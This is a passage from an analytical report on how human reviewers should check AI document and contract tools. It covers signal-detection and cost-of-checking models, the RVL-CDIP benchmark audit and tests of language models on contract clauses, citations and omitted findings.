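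The tool's flags should also affect the reviewer's threshold. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the best strategy uses a lenient criterion for flagged items and a strict one for the rest. Suppose a tool flags 90% of problematic clauses and 5% of harmless ones. To call an unflagged clause problematic, the reviewer should then require evidence about 170 times as strong as for a flagged one. This is reasonable on average, but it makes her hardest to convince about the problems the tool missed. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that AI recommendations change how much evidence people consider sufficient, and so which errors they make, even when performance looks the same.

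The theory also assumes that the reviewer has some evidence to weigh. A lawyer who sees only clause 14 has no evidence of the exception on page 3. Her sensitivity to that error is zero, so lowering her threshold would make her challenge more caps, but correct ones just as often as incomplete ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also treats monitoring as signal detection, and the first precondition it lists is that the person has access to the relevant information.

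### When the reviewer changes correct answers

So far a false alarm has cost only some time. If the reviewer goes further and replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, she adds an error. With w as the share of correct answers that she wrongly changes,

final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

A human check reduces errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × w, where e is the tool's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and w is the share of its correct answers that she changes to wrong ones. If the tool errs 5% of the time and she catches 80% of the errors, w must stay below about 4.2%. With a 2% error rate and a 40% catch rate, the limit is about 0.8%, or one correct answer in 120.

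In a 2025 paper in *IEEE Transactions on Human-Machine Systems*, Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey examined why highly reliable decision support often leads to suboptimal performance. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* explains their argument plainly. When an AI system is more accurate than a person, the two together often do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. The article suggests that people want to contribute, underestimate how good the system is, and trust human judgment more than a machine's. It also notes that they usually can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong.

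Some experiments fit this account. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people did a signal detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. With the aid, they always performed below the best achievable level, and they fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber gave 36 people a financial fraud task with a decision support tool. Only those who knew the tool was 100% reliable followed it systematically.

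This can coexist with complacency. People in such tasks usually judge each case themselves and then reconcile their opinion with the machine's, whereas a lawyer confirming her three-hundredth liability cap may not have formed an opinion at all. The same reviewer could dispute the tool's correct flags and still overlook what it missed. The comparison with the AI alone is also an average. A tool that beats lawyers overall may well do worse than they do on the 200 unusual clauses, and if so, advising them to defer to it more would cause harm on those clauses.

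### When checking is worth its cost

A check pays for itself if the errors it catches would have cost more than the checking. Let k be the cost of checking one item, L the expected cost of an escaped error and R the cost of repairing an error found in time. Checking is worthwhile if

e × c × (L − R) > k

Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each caught error saves 250 minutes of later work. The break-even error rate is then 2 ÷ (0.8 × 250) = 1%. The tool in the 10,000-clause example errs on 1.09% of clauses, so checking every clause is just worthwhile, saving a net 30 hours. Checking only the 200 unusual clauses would save about 193 hours if someone could identify them, and about 68 hours even if the check caught only 30% of errors.

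Checking for findings the tool missed takes much longer. If reading the whole supplier contract takes two hours and catches 80% of overlooked exceptions, and there is a 1% chance that the tool overlooked one, the reading is worthwhile only if each catch saves more than the cost of 250 hours of a lawyer's time. It might for uncapped liability in a large acquisition, but it wouldn't for most other terms.

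The rule treats a check as all or nothing, but a reviewer can also decide how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which an error that is present takes κ minutes to find on average. Another minute of looking is worthwhile as long as the chance that an undetected error remains is above

κ ÷ (L − R)

With κ at 5 minutes, L at 600 and R at 10, this is 0.85%. A reviewer who knows the tool's true error rate checks each draft until the chance of a remaining error falls to that level. This takes her about nine minutes per draft if the tool errs 5% of the time and about four if it errs 2% of the time, but the chance of a remaining error is 0.85% in both cases. A better tool therefore saves her time without making the final work more accurate, until its error rate falls below the threshold and she can stop checking altogether.

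If the reviewer underestimates the tool's error rate by some factor, escaped errors increase by the same factor, as long as she still checks at all. In the example where the tool's error rate fell from 5% to 2%, a well-informed reviewer with a threshold of 1.0% would catch 80% of the errors before the update and 50% after it, which is exactly the break-even point. Lijo's model predicts a catch rate of 40% for a reviewer who thinks the error rate is 1.7% when it is really 2%. On these assumptions, even slightly too much trust makes the final results worse than they were before the update. The exact figures depend on how quickly searching finds errors, but in the model, more trust than the tool deserves never reduces escaped errors, whatever the search is like.

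Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, which checked short briefs by looking up figures in company filings. Their instructions gave the cost of each lookup and of letting an error through. When the true error rate was 30% but the reviewers were told it was 3%, 29 of 40 reviews looked up nothing, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. None got through when the reviewers were told the true rate. Reviewers corrected every wrong figure when they looked at a line that exposed it, so errors got through only when they didn't look. The reviewers were copies of one model following stated costs, so the result is better evidence for the logic than for how people will behave.

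In nearly all the reviews in a related test, the reviewer checked either everything or nothing, and the switch came at a stated error rate between 2% and 5%. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) also finds sudden jumps in a general model of people who delegate work and then choose how hard to verify it. If human reviewers behave this way, their catch rate could collapse after a small improvement in the tool.

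### When less checking counts as complacency

Even a person who checks a reliable tool as often as she should will sometimes miss an error. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed error therefore doesn't prove complacency, and that researchers first have to work out how often an ideal monitor would have checked. They add, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". The well-informed reviewer in Lijo's model is not complacent by Moray and Inagaki's standard, despite missing half of the errors after the update.

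The standard is hard to apply, because different models give different ideal rates. Lijo's ideal rate depends on how reliable the automation is, but the one in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* doesn't. That paper calculated the ideal rate for a flight simulation and compared it with data from earlier experiments. People using constantly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than others did, but they became more efficient over time, which is not what we would expect if they were complacent.

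A reviewer can also meet the standard on average but fall far short of it on unusual documents. A reviewer who correctly believes that a tool errs on 1.09% of clauses, but can't tell which clauses are unusual, underestimates its error rate on the unusual ones by a factor of about 28. From three hundred correct caps in a row, she learns a good deal about ordinary caps but almost nothing about exceptions hidden in definitions. Her belief is reasonable given what she has seen. Mackowiak and Wiederholt (2011), in *Inattention to Rare Events*, reach a similar conclusion about economic decisions. In their model, people who can process only limited information are unprepared for an event if it is improbable and the right response to it is unrelated to the one in normal times.

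The ideal rate also depends on whose time counts. In Lijo's example an escaped error leads to 600 minutes of lost time, but much of that may fall on someone other than the reviewer. If she loses only 60 of those minutes, her threshold for checking rises from 0.85% to 10%, and it makes sense for her not to check a tool that is wrong 5% of the time. Her employer would see the same skipped checks that complacency produces, but telling her to pay more attention wouldn't change her reason for skipping them.

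## Tests of document tools on unfamiliar page types and layouts

The number of errors that escape a reviewer depends partly on how much worse the tool performs on unusual documents than on ordinary ones. For tools that sort pages by type, most of the evidence comes from RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned pages from tobacco litigation. Developers train models on 320,000 of the pages and test them on 40,000, and the best published model labels 98.8% of the test pages correctly. Larson and Leach surveyed 34 papers with results on RVL-CDIP and found that 23 tested page classification on no other documents.

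### The first tests outside the tobacco archive

In 2022, Larson and colleagues built two new test sets from web searches and DocumentCloud, a public repository of government and legal documents. RVL-CDIP-N contains 1,002 documents from 12 of the 16 categories in the RVL-CDIP benchmark, mostly newer than the benchmark. The researchers included only clear-cut examples. RVL-CDIP-O originally contained 3,415 documents that fit none of the 16 categories, and later work uses 2,915.

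The six models tested were right on 87% to 93% of the benchmark's own test pages but only 56% to 79% of the newer documents. Among the newer documents, every model recognised at least 92% of the scientific publications, but none recognised more than 41% of the product specifications.

One possible explanation was that the models had learned to rely on the specks and smudges of old scanners, which most of the newer documents lack. To test this, the researchers added artificial scanner noise to the new pages. The noise made little difference to most models, and the best one, DiT, dropped from 78.6% to 70.6%.

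### What the audit found in the benchmark

These results did not show how much of the problem came from the models and how much from their training data. In an October 2026 audit, Larson and Leach examined the data and then tested 25 models, including some released after 2022.

The RVL-CDIP dataset had no written definitions of its categories until researchers wrote some, and seven student annotators then spent about two years checking all 400,000 pages against them. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. The error rate was 31.3% for letters (many of which were really memos) and 1.5% for résumés. A model that scores 98.8% on such a test must be reproducing most of the wrong labels. The test set includes 54 placeholder pages that read "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE". Most pages of this kind are labeled "advertisement", and all 45 classifiers trained on the original labels classified all 54 as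 advertisements.

Software that looks for labelling mistakes found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels. It flags pages where a trained model's prediction differs from the label, but the models had learned the same mistakes. A company that trains a classifier on its own past filing decisions should probably expect the same difficulty.

The audit also found that at least 35.2% of the test pages have an identical or closely matching page in the training set, such as the same form filled in with different details. Among specifications, the share is 82.2%. The trained models were 1.8 to 4.2 points less accurate on test pages without such a match. Those pages don't seem to be inherently harder, because general image models not trained on the benchmark did about as well on them as on the full set.

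The parties to the lawsuits stamped tracking numbers on their documents, and these numbers appear on about 92% of the pages. Larson and Leach trained a classifier using only the numbers' position on the page, their appearance, and the categories of pages with similar numbers in the training set. It labelled 69.2% of the test pages correctly, compared with about 6% for guessing. On handwritten pages, 99.9% of the numbers start with a 5. Documents of the same type tend to have neighbouring numbers, perhaps because the companies had kept them in the same files.

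The researchers erased the numbers from the test pages to check whether the models were using them to predict the category. Seven models that read only the page image lost 3.1 to 4.8 points, and Donut, a widely used public model, fell from 95.2% to 84.2%. Most of the general models that had never trained on the benchmark improved slightly. The image models lost the most (11.6 to 18.3 points) on pages that fit no category, fit several or left the annotators unsure. The content of such pages doesn't clearly support the label, so the number is an especially useful clue. After training on corrected labels, the models lost at most 1.5 points when the numbers were erased.

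Surprisingly, fixing the labels, duplicates and numbers together raised the accuracy of the 13 retrained models by 0.9 to 2.9 points, because correcting the labels helped more than the other two changes hurt. The defects had therefore lowered these models' scores overall, and they reduced accuracy much more on documents from elsewhere.

### Newer documents

The audit's results for six of the models show how poorly the benchmark score predicts accuracy on newer documents:

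| Model | What it reads | Benchmark test pages | Newer documents | Newer documents, after training on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Page image | 90.9% | 66.6% | 78.1% |
| DiT | Page image | 92.8% | 71.2% | 86.9% |
| RoBERTa | Recognised text | 92.5% | 88.8% | 92.5% |
| LayoutLMv3 | Text, its position and the image | 94.8% | 83.7% | 97.2% |
| SigLIP 2 (not trained on RVL-CDIP) | Page image | 54.0% | 93.1% | – |
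| Jev 1.13 (not trained on RVL-CDIP) | Page image | 72.1% | 95.4% | – |

The seven image models were 21.6 to 27.9 points less accurate on newer documents than on the benchmark's test pages. The two text-only models lost 3.7 and 5.7 points, presumably because the wording of invoices has changed less since the 1970s than their appearance has.

Newer documents don't have litigation numbers, but training the image models on pages without the numbers gave almost no improvement on newer documents and lowered some models' scores by up to 3.4 points. A model can therefore rely on a shortcut such as these numbers and still fail on new documents mainly for another reason.

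The wrong labels mattered far more. Training on corrected labels raised the image models' accuracy on newer documents by 10.0 to 15.7 points, though they still scored well below their benchmark results. LayoutLMv3 rose from 83.7% to 97.2%, and almost all of that gain came from the 176 handwritten pages. It recognised only 16% to 31% of these pages when trained on the original labels, depending on the training run, and 93% when trained on the corrected ones. These figures imply that it was already right on about 95% to 98% of the other 826 documents. An office that receives no handwriting might therefore barely have noticed the problem, but the tool would have been close to useless for handwritten claim forms.

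A tool that reads only recognised text can also miss that a page is handwritten, because the text doesn't show it. Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a list of options, identified 22% of the handwritten pages from their text and 80% from their images.

SigLIP 2, a general image model that had never trained on the benchmark, classified barely half of its test pages correctly but beat every image model trained on the benchmark on newer documents. One reason is probably that the newer documents are clear-cut examples, whereas the tobacco archive has peculiar filing conventions, such as putting many press releases under "presentation". A test of four language models supports this explanation. When the instructions described the archive's conventions, Llama 4 Maverick made 19.1% fewer errors on the benchmark but only 4.1% fewer on newer documents. With the same instructions, Qwen 3 32B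 made slightly fewer errors on the benchmark and 26% more on newer documents. Much of the apparent skill at classifying documents is therefore knowledge of one archive's filing conventions.

### Documents that fit no category

Software can set an out-of-scope document aside only if the classifier's confidence in its label is low. In Larson and Leach's comparison, confidence seemed to separate the benchmark's own pages from out-of-scope ones fairly well. Five image models had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.93, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

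The same five models' AUCs fell sharply, to between 0.59 and 0.67, when the valid documents were also newer ones, as they would be in a working office. Their confidence had mostly reflected whether a page looked like an old scan. Results for models that read only text hardly changed.

Even the text models' confidence scores weren't reliable enough to screen for out-of-scope documents. With the threshold set to keep 95% of the valid newer documents, the best of 13 trained models still accepts 59.5% of the out-of-scope ones. If an office received 900 valid documents and 100 out-of-scope ones, the tool would accept 855 of the valid documents and about 60 of the others, mislabeling all 60. A reviewer who saw only the rejected documents would get 45 valid ones and about 40 out-of-scope ones.

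Cleaner training data helped with this only to a limited extent. With corrected labels, LayoutLMv3 accepted as few as 47.9% of the out-of-scope documents. But in all nine pairs of models that the researchers compared, the version trained on corrected labels was also more confident about out-of-scope documents. The gap between confidence in valid and out-of-scope documents widened only because confidence in valid documents rose more. SigLIP 2 accepted 24.5% of out-of-scope documents with one formula for confidence and 80.2% with another. An office would need its own out-of-scope documents to find out which formula to use.

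Four language models that were given "none of the above" as an option rejected between 3.1% and 64.2% of the out-of-scope documents, depending on the model and the instructions. Llama 4 Maverick never rejected more than 8.0%. Mistral 7B often ignored the option and invented a label, such as "legal document", which would at least alert a person that something was wrong. The researchers didn't measure how often the models would reject valid documents, so the higher figures may partly reflect a greater readiness to reject any document. All four models are also much weaker than the best current ones.

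### Unfamiliar layouts

A tool can also fail by misreading the page before it chooses a label. El Hachem and colleagues tested a small page reader on unfamiliar layouts, and its F1 score rose from 0.37 to 0.92 when it had a map of each page. Without the map, the model left out most of the text (recall was 0.26), although almost everything it wrote was on the page (precision was 0.94). With the map, recall rose to 0.90 and precision was 0.95.

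The output left out about three quarters of the text, so a later search for a clause could miss it. A reviewer who compared a few lines of the output with the page would still find them correct. On familiar pages, the same model had an F1 of 0.84 without the map and 0.85 with it, so an ordinary test would have given little reason to add the map.

The model's other common failure, repeating itself endlessly, is easier to catch because software can stop any output that runs too long. On 26,000 pages from seven industries, the average rate of these loops fell from 3.9% to 2.4% with the map. For human-resources documents, it fell from 7.4% to 3.6%. The map added about 15% to processing time.

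The improvement may not be due to the map alone, since the researchers also trained the model further to use it. The model is tiny by current standards, with 258 million parameters, and larger models may benefit less from the map. On a separate public test of English pages, the map cut the model's text error from 0.78 to 0.17, where 0 is perfect, but the far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.055. The unfamiliar pages are proprietary, so outsiders can't check how unusual they are.

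### Extracting facts from bank cheques

Document tools can make frequent errors even on forms that follow a template. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven systems on 750 artificial bank cheques, asking each for the payee, amount, date and bank. GPT-5 had the best F1 of the commercial systems, 0.928, but got all four facts right on only 41.7% of the cheques. The best open model, which the researchers had trained on 2,998 similar cheques, had an F1 of 0.985 and got all four right on 88.9%.

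The errors fell into three types, some much easier for a reviewer to notice than others. The smallest models repeated themselves until they reached their output limit, and the receiving software couldn't read 30.7% of one model's outputs as a result. Medium-sized models misspelled payees by confusing similar letters, such as "g" and "y", which a reviewer would notice only by comparing the names letter by letter. The commercial models tended to return every string on the cheque that looked like a date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 686 wrong dates along with 304 right ones. Better instructions raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on dates only from about 79% to 81%.

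The researchers then tested some of the trained models on 400 Indian-style cheques from a public collection, which came from different banks and used a different date format. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.593, down from 0.983 on the familiar cheques, and gave the same date, 06/05/2024, for all 400. Patel and colleagues trace this to the training data, in which every cheque was from 2024, though that explains the year better than the day and month. The date would look plausible on any single cheque, so a reviewer would have to compare it with the image to notice an error, but anyone who looked down a column of all 400 dates would see the problem at once.

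SmolVLM2-2.2B was weaker on familiar cheques but held up better on the Indian ones, going from 0.906 to 0.788. When the researchers trained it separately on insurance forms with 36 fields, it got 29.2% of the fields right, while a model less than a quarter of its size got 89.5%. Neither a model's score on familiar documents nor its robustness on one kind of form predicted how well it would do on another kind.

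### What a benchmark can't show about one office's documents

An overall score depends on the mix of documents in the test, as the handwritten pages showed. An office could use a benchmark's category scores to recalculate the average for its own mix, but the rarer categories usually contain too few examples for a precise score. In the 2022 tests, DiT recognised 36 of 39 scientific publications, which is consistent with a true rate from about 80% to 97%.

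Offices also define document categories differently. Larson and Leach had to decide how to distinguish letters from memos, and they acknowledge that another team would draw some of the lines elsewhere. A tool that matched their definitions perfectly could still misfile an office's letters.

Most of the models in these studies are also small or more than a year old. An office with a newer tool would need to test it on the office's own documents to find out whether it makes the same errors.

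A test like this would never reach the exception on page 3 of the supplier contract, because RVL-CDIP has no category for contracts and the researchers kept only the first page of each document in the two newer test sets. Even a test that included page 3 might not reveal the problem, because the page has an ordinary layout and is easy to read. A tool could identify the document as a contract, transcribe every word correctly and still report a standard liability cap with no exceptions.

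## Tests of language models on altered and unusual contract clauses

A tool that reads every page correctly can still miss an unusual clause, so researchers also test how well language models find and judge clauses. Two of the main tests build on CUAD, the collection of expert-labelled commercial contracts.

### What a fixed list of clause types can measure

CUAD's contracts come from EDGAR, the database of American companies' regulatory filings. Law students with 70 to 100 hours of special training marked the passages for each of 41 categories, and experienced lawyers supervised their work. Some categories are simple facts, such as the parties and the governing law. Others are terms that could cost a buyer money, such as a "most favored nation" clause, which entitles a customer to any better terms the supplier gives someone else. Each category comes with a question, and the marked passages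 are the right answer. If the students marked nothing, the right answer is that the contract has no such clause.

A score on CUAD therefore covers only those 41 categories, none of which concerns data protection. If a contract gave the customer just 24 hours to report a data leak, a model's score would be the same whether or not it pointed out the clause. A tool with a fixed list of questions has the same kind of gap. To measure how well models find clauses that nobody listed, experts would have to read each contract without a list and record everything that matters. That takes much longer, and the experts would probably disagree more often.

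CUAD has a category, "Uncapped Liability", that covers the exception on page 3 of the supplier contract. Results on CUAD can therefore show how well models find such exceptions in general, but not how they handle one inside a definition.

### Common and rare clause types

For *ContractEval*, Liu and colleagues ran 19 models on 102 CUAD contracts. A model got credit for finding a clause only if its answer included the whole passage the students had marked. GPT-4.1 mini, one of the two best models, had an F1 of around 0.9 on governing law and the parties' names, but close to zero on uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and the notice needed to stop a renewal. The open model Gemma 3 12B did equally badly on these last three.

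The researchers conclude that models struggle with less common or more complex clauses, but their results can't separate the effect of rarity from that of complexity. An exception to a liability cap is rarer than a governing-law clause, but it is also harder to recognise, and it may be spread over several sentences that the answer must include in full. One way to separate the two effects would be to write the same exception in common and uncommon wording and place both versions at the same point in a contract. There are also few examples of rare clauses to test on, since a clause type that appears in 5% of contracts would appear in about five of the 102.

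The study reports two combined scores, F1 and F2 (which gives recall more weight), and recall and precision follow from them:

| Model | Recall | Precision | Wrongly replied "no related clause" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 60% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 38% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 45% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 49% | 59% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, compressed | 35% | 73% | 30.6% |

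Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 29% of the marked passages. It almost never wrongly replied that there was no clause; in nearly all the failures, it returned text that didn't include the whole passage. Some of these answers were probably good enough, since leaving out a closing phrase counts as a failure. But quoting clause 14 of the supplier contract without the exception would be the same kind of failure, and the quotation would look ordinary to a reviewer.

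Gemini had a low rate of wrong negatives, but judging from the scores, it also returned text for roughly half of the questions that had no relevant clause, compared with about a fifth for GPT-4.1. A reviewer would have to read and dismiss all of that text.

Law firms that want to keep client documents on their own computers often need smaller models, which missed more clauses than larger ones. Qwen3 8B wrongly replied "no related clause" 24.8% of the time. A compressed version that needs a quarter of the memory did so 30.6% of the time. Letting the uncompressed model reason before answering cut its rate to 11.0%.

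Newer models do well on facts that contracts of a given type normally contain. In *ExtractBench* (2026), GPT-5 got 86.9% of 130 facts right across ten credit agreements, and Gemini 3 Pro got 84.6%. Two Claude models returned no valid output for any of the ten, a failure that software can detect.

Identifying the problems in a clause seems to be harder for language models than drafting a contract from agreed terms. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes an open model for Japanese law. Its developers gave a version adapted for contracts a business scenario and one clause, and asked it to list the risks and points to negotiate. Its answers covered 24% of the points in the official commentary on those clauses. It scored 83% when it drafted whole contracts from a list of agreed terms. The two scores use different scales, and a sensible lawyer might omit some of the commentary's points. Still, the model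 is given the terms to include when it drafts, whereas in a review it has to work out for itself what is missing or risky.

### Contracts with planted flaws

Researchers can also alter contracts, so that they know what is wrong with each one. For the CLAUSE benchmark, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, used Gemini 2.0 Flash to plant flaws in contracts from CUAD and another collection, ContractNLI. This produced more than 7,500 altered contracts with five types of flaw:

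- ambiguous wording
- omission of necessary information
- inconsistent use of defined terms
- structural damage, such as a broken cross-reference
- direct contradictions

Each of the five types of planted flaw comes in two versions, one that conflicts with the rest of the contract and one that conflicts with the law. Three language-technology researchers checked 13,275 of the flaws and accepted 98.6% of them. The project's legal expert confirmed only that the ten resulting kinds were realistic.

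The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, a model says whether a contract contains any discrepancy. In the second, it decides whether an altered contract conflicts with itself, with the law or with neither. In the third, it finds the flawed passages, explains what is wrong and, where relevant, names the law.

On the yes-or-no task, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest F1 of the four models on the CUAD contracts. For ambiguities that conflict with the law, its recall was 91.8%, its precision 48.7% and its accuracy 48.1%. These three figures determine all the others. Per 1,000 contracts, they work out as follows:

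| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered contracts | 454 | 41 | 495 |
| Original contracts | 478 | 27 | 505 |

The model flagged 92% of the altered contracts and 95% of the originals, so its flags were not useful for identifying contracts with planted flaws. Its sensitivity (d′) was about −0.2, where zero means no ability to tell the two apart. Flagging every contract would have given an F1 of 0.66, higher than the model's 0.64.

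F1 is also misleading for comparing the two collections. Roy Choudhury and colleagues report that models did worse on ContractNLI, where Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 for contradictions of the law was 0.52, compared with 0.64 on CUAD. But only about a third of the ContractNLI contracts in that test were altered, and when flaws are rarer, precision and therefore F1 fall even if the model is equally good. Gemini flagged 96% of the altered contracts there and 88% of the originals, so it told them apart slightly better than on CUAD.

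There are two reasons to doubt all of the yes-or-no results. First, the originals are real contracts, and some must contain ambiguities of their own, so a "yes" may be correct even when the benchmark counts it as an error. Second, for the same kind of flaw, GPT-4o mini flagged 48% of the altered CUAD contracts but about 82% of the originals. That is much worse than guessing, which suggests that the two sets differed in some way besides the planted flaws.

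Finding and explaining flaws is closer to what a reviewer needs. Two AI judges generally gave the models' explanations about 4 out of 5 for clarity, but between 1.4 and 2.6 for completeness. No model named the right law more than 14% of the time. When the instructions included a worked example, models missed fewer flaws but reported more false ones.

CLAUSE measures how well models detect subtle flaws, but it doesn't test them on rare ones. A language model wrote the changes, probably in fairly standard contract language, and each kind of flaw appears more than a thousand times. The four models tested are all more than a year old, and current ones may do much better.

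### Errors that a model can look up

A newer test suggests that models can find very subtle errors if they have a source to check against. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from American appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021. Some excerpts cited cases that don't exist. In others, the researchers replaced one or two words of a quotation with synonyms, changed a page number or misstated what a court had decided. They also included misstatements that earlier language models had made.

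GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors by itself and 84.4% when it could search legal databases and the web. With search, it found 95.2% of the altered quotations, even though a swapped synonym is a very subtle error. It found only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, largely because free legal databases often omit page numbers. A contract tool rarely has a comparable source to check against, because nothing outside the supplier contract states which exceptions the contract should contain.

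GPT-5 had high recall, but only 40.8% of its flags were right. About a quarter of the citations in the dataset contained an error. If one in 15 did, and GPT-5's recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, only about one flag in eight would be right. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, was right in 76.1% of its flags but found only 62.8% of the errors.

The test also included 132 correct citations that the main free database doesn't contain, often because the cases are obscure. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. Weaker models seem to treat unfamiliar cases as fake, while stronger models look for them elsewhere.

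The researchers found that 36.7% of GPT-5's misses on three kinds of error happened because it reached its limit of 30 steps before it had checked the citation. A tool could warn reviewers by listing such citations as unchecked. GPT-5 also found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs, so this kind of checking can already add to human review.

### What a narrow question leaves out

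A model can also leave out a problem that it is able to report, just because the question was about something else. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this with 64 short descriptions of chest scans. Each mentioned a lung nodule and a second, more urgent finding, such as trapped air that was collapsing a lung. When Shin asked for all significant findings, four models reported the urgent one almost every time. When he asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they reported it much less often:

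| Model | Reported the urgent finding when asked about the nodule |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

When instructed to mention only the nodule, none of the models reported the urgent finding, which mostly shows that they followed the instruction. The results in the table are more worrying because, with an ordinary request for a work-up, the model is free to mention anything else.

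Stronger models didn't reliably avoid the problem. On a smaller set of 24 scenarios, GPT-5 never reported the urgent finding when asked about the nodule, although only nine pairs of its answers were usable. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in at least 83% of cases, even when told to mention only the nodule. The difference seems to depend more on how a company trains its models than on how capable they are.

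These hazards were neither rare nor subtle, so the study measures the effect of the question alone. The effect was weaker in a parallel set of driving scenarios, where the hazards were more obvious. Contract tools typically ask one narrow question per clause type, so a model asked for the liability cap could be given page 3 and still answer only "twelve months' fees". Shin didn't test contracts, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

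Asking more questions helped some models. Claude Haiku 4.5 never reported the urgent finding when asked one narrow question about the nodule, but reported it 88% of the time when asked three. Its answers also became longer, which may have left more room for other findings. The OpenAI models never reported the urgent finding in either case.

A separate check worked better. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original descriptions and 24 of GPT-4o mini's reports, none of which mentioned the urgent finding, and asked it to flag any critical omission. It restored the finding in all 24. It also raised three false alerts on 24 descriptions without a second finding. False alerts could be a bigger problem with a forty-page contract, which contains many more things that a model might flag.

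### Polished clauses with missing parts

Models also leave things out of clauses they write themselves. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) had four small, inexpensive models draft 8,869 clauses of 22 types. A panel of three AI models scored each clause on nine aspects, from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (void, illegal or likely to cause litigation). The clause's final score was its worst one. A clause that scored 1 on eight aspects and 4 on the other would therefore get a final score of 4, even though its average of 1.3 would look excellent.

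By this standard, 23.9% of the clauses were ready to use, 36.3% were ambiguous or risky, and 22.9% were seriously problematic or possibly unenforceable. Only seven clauses got the worst score. The share of clauses scoring 4 or 5 ranged from 12.8% for GPT-5.4 Nano, the best result, to 27.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the worst.

The models were relatively good at formal drafting and weaker at allocating risk and complying with regulations. GPT-5.4 Nano, for example, sometimes capped a supplier's liability at the fees paid but left out the usual exceptions for breaches of confidentiality, fraud and intellectual property infringement. Every sentence in such a clause can be clear and correct, so a reviewer notices the omission only if she knows which exceptions to expect.

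The percentages are less certain than the general pattern. The result depends on the worst of nine scores, so it is sensitive to mistakes by the panel. If the panel had a 5% chance of scoring each aspect too harshly, and these mistakes were independent, 37% of perfect clauses would get at least one bad score. One panel member was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was also one of the models tested, though this evidently didn't help its ranking. The study used common clause types, so it measures completeness and legal quality, not how models handle rare terms.

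### Better results on questions of contract law

The strongest evidence in favour of language models comes from a comparison with law professors. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, recruited 16 contract-law professors from 14 American law schools. The professors wrote questions like those first-year students ask, and answered some of the 40 the researchers selected. They then compared 2,918 pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the answer in each pair that they would rather give a student.

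Professors preferred the AI answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time, and every professor preferred AI answers overall. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as likely to mislead students or hinder their learning, compared with 12.1% of the professors' answers. The preference was almost as strong for questions that applied the law to invented facts as for questions about established rules. Length, clarity and other features of style explained only part of the preference. The AI answers came from two 2025 systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM. When the researchers used another model as the judge, newer systems such as Claude Opus 4.7 also beat the professors.

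As Williams points out, the study measured which answer experts preferred, not whether it was correct. But the professors knew the subject well and rarely flagged the AI answers as misleading, which is at least indirect evidence of accuracy. These results would be hard to explain if the models had only a superficial grasp of contract law.

The main difference between the professors' task and contract review is that each question already identified the legal issue. The issue is also already identified in the setting of *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which reports that AI can help judges reach the right result when a contract doesn't address a disputed point. The parties have already found such a gap by the time a judge considers it.

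This may explain much of the difference between these results and the poor ones on uncapped liability. If the lawyer asked whether an exception inside a definition can lift a liability cap, a good model would probably give her a sound answer. But she would think to ask only if she already suspected the supplier contract contained one.

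## Laboratory experiments on people monitoring automated systems

Whether the lawyer suspects an exception depends partly on how closely she is still looking when she reaches the supplier contract. Psychologists have studied how well people keep looking since the 1940s, mostly with dials, simulated cockpits and medical images. Their experiments show four effects that can lower a reviewer's catch rate, and any of them can occur without the others:

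| Effect | When people miss more | In contract review |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | They have been watching for a long time | The lawyer overlooks an error late in a session that she would have caught at the start |
| Prevalence effect | Targets are rare | She misses a larger share of the tool's errors because it makes so few |
| Divided attention | Other work competes with a task that automation seems to handle well | She drafts her report while confirming the tool's answers |
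| Deference to advice | A machine has already suggested an answer | She accepts a cap that she would have read correctly by herself |

The vigilance decrement and the prevalence effect also occur when people work without automation. Automation complacency comes mostly from divided attention, while automation bias is largely deference to the system.

### Watching for a long time

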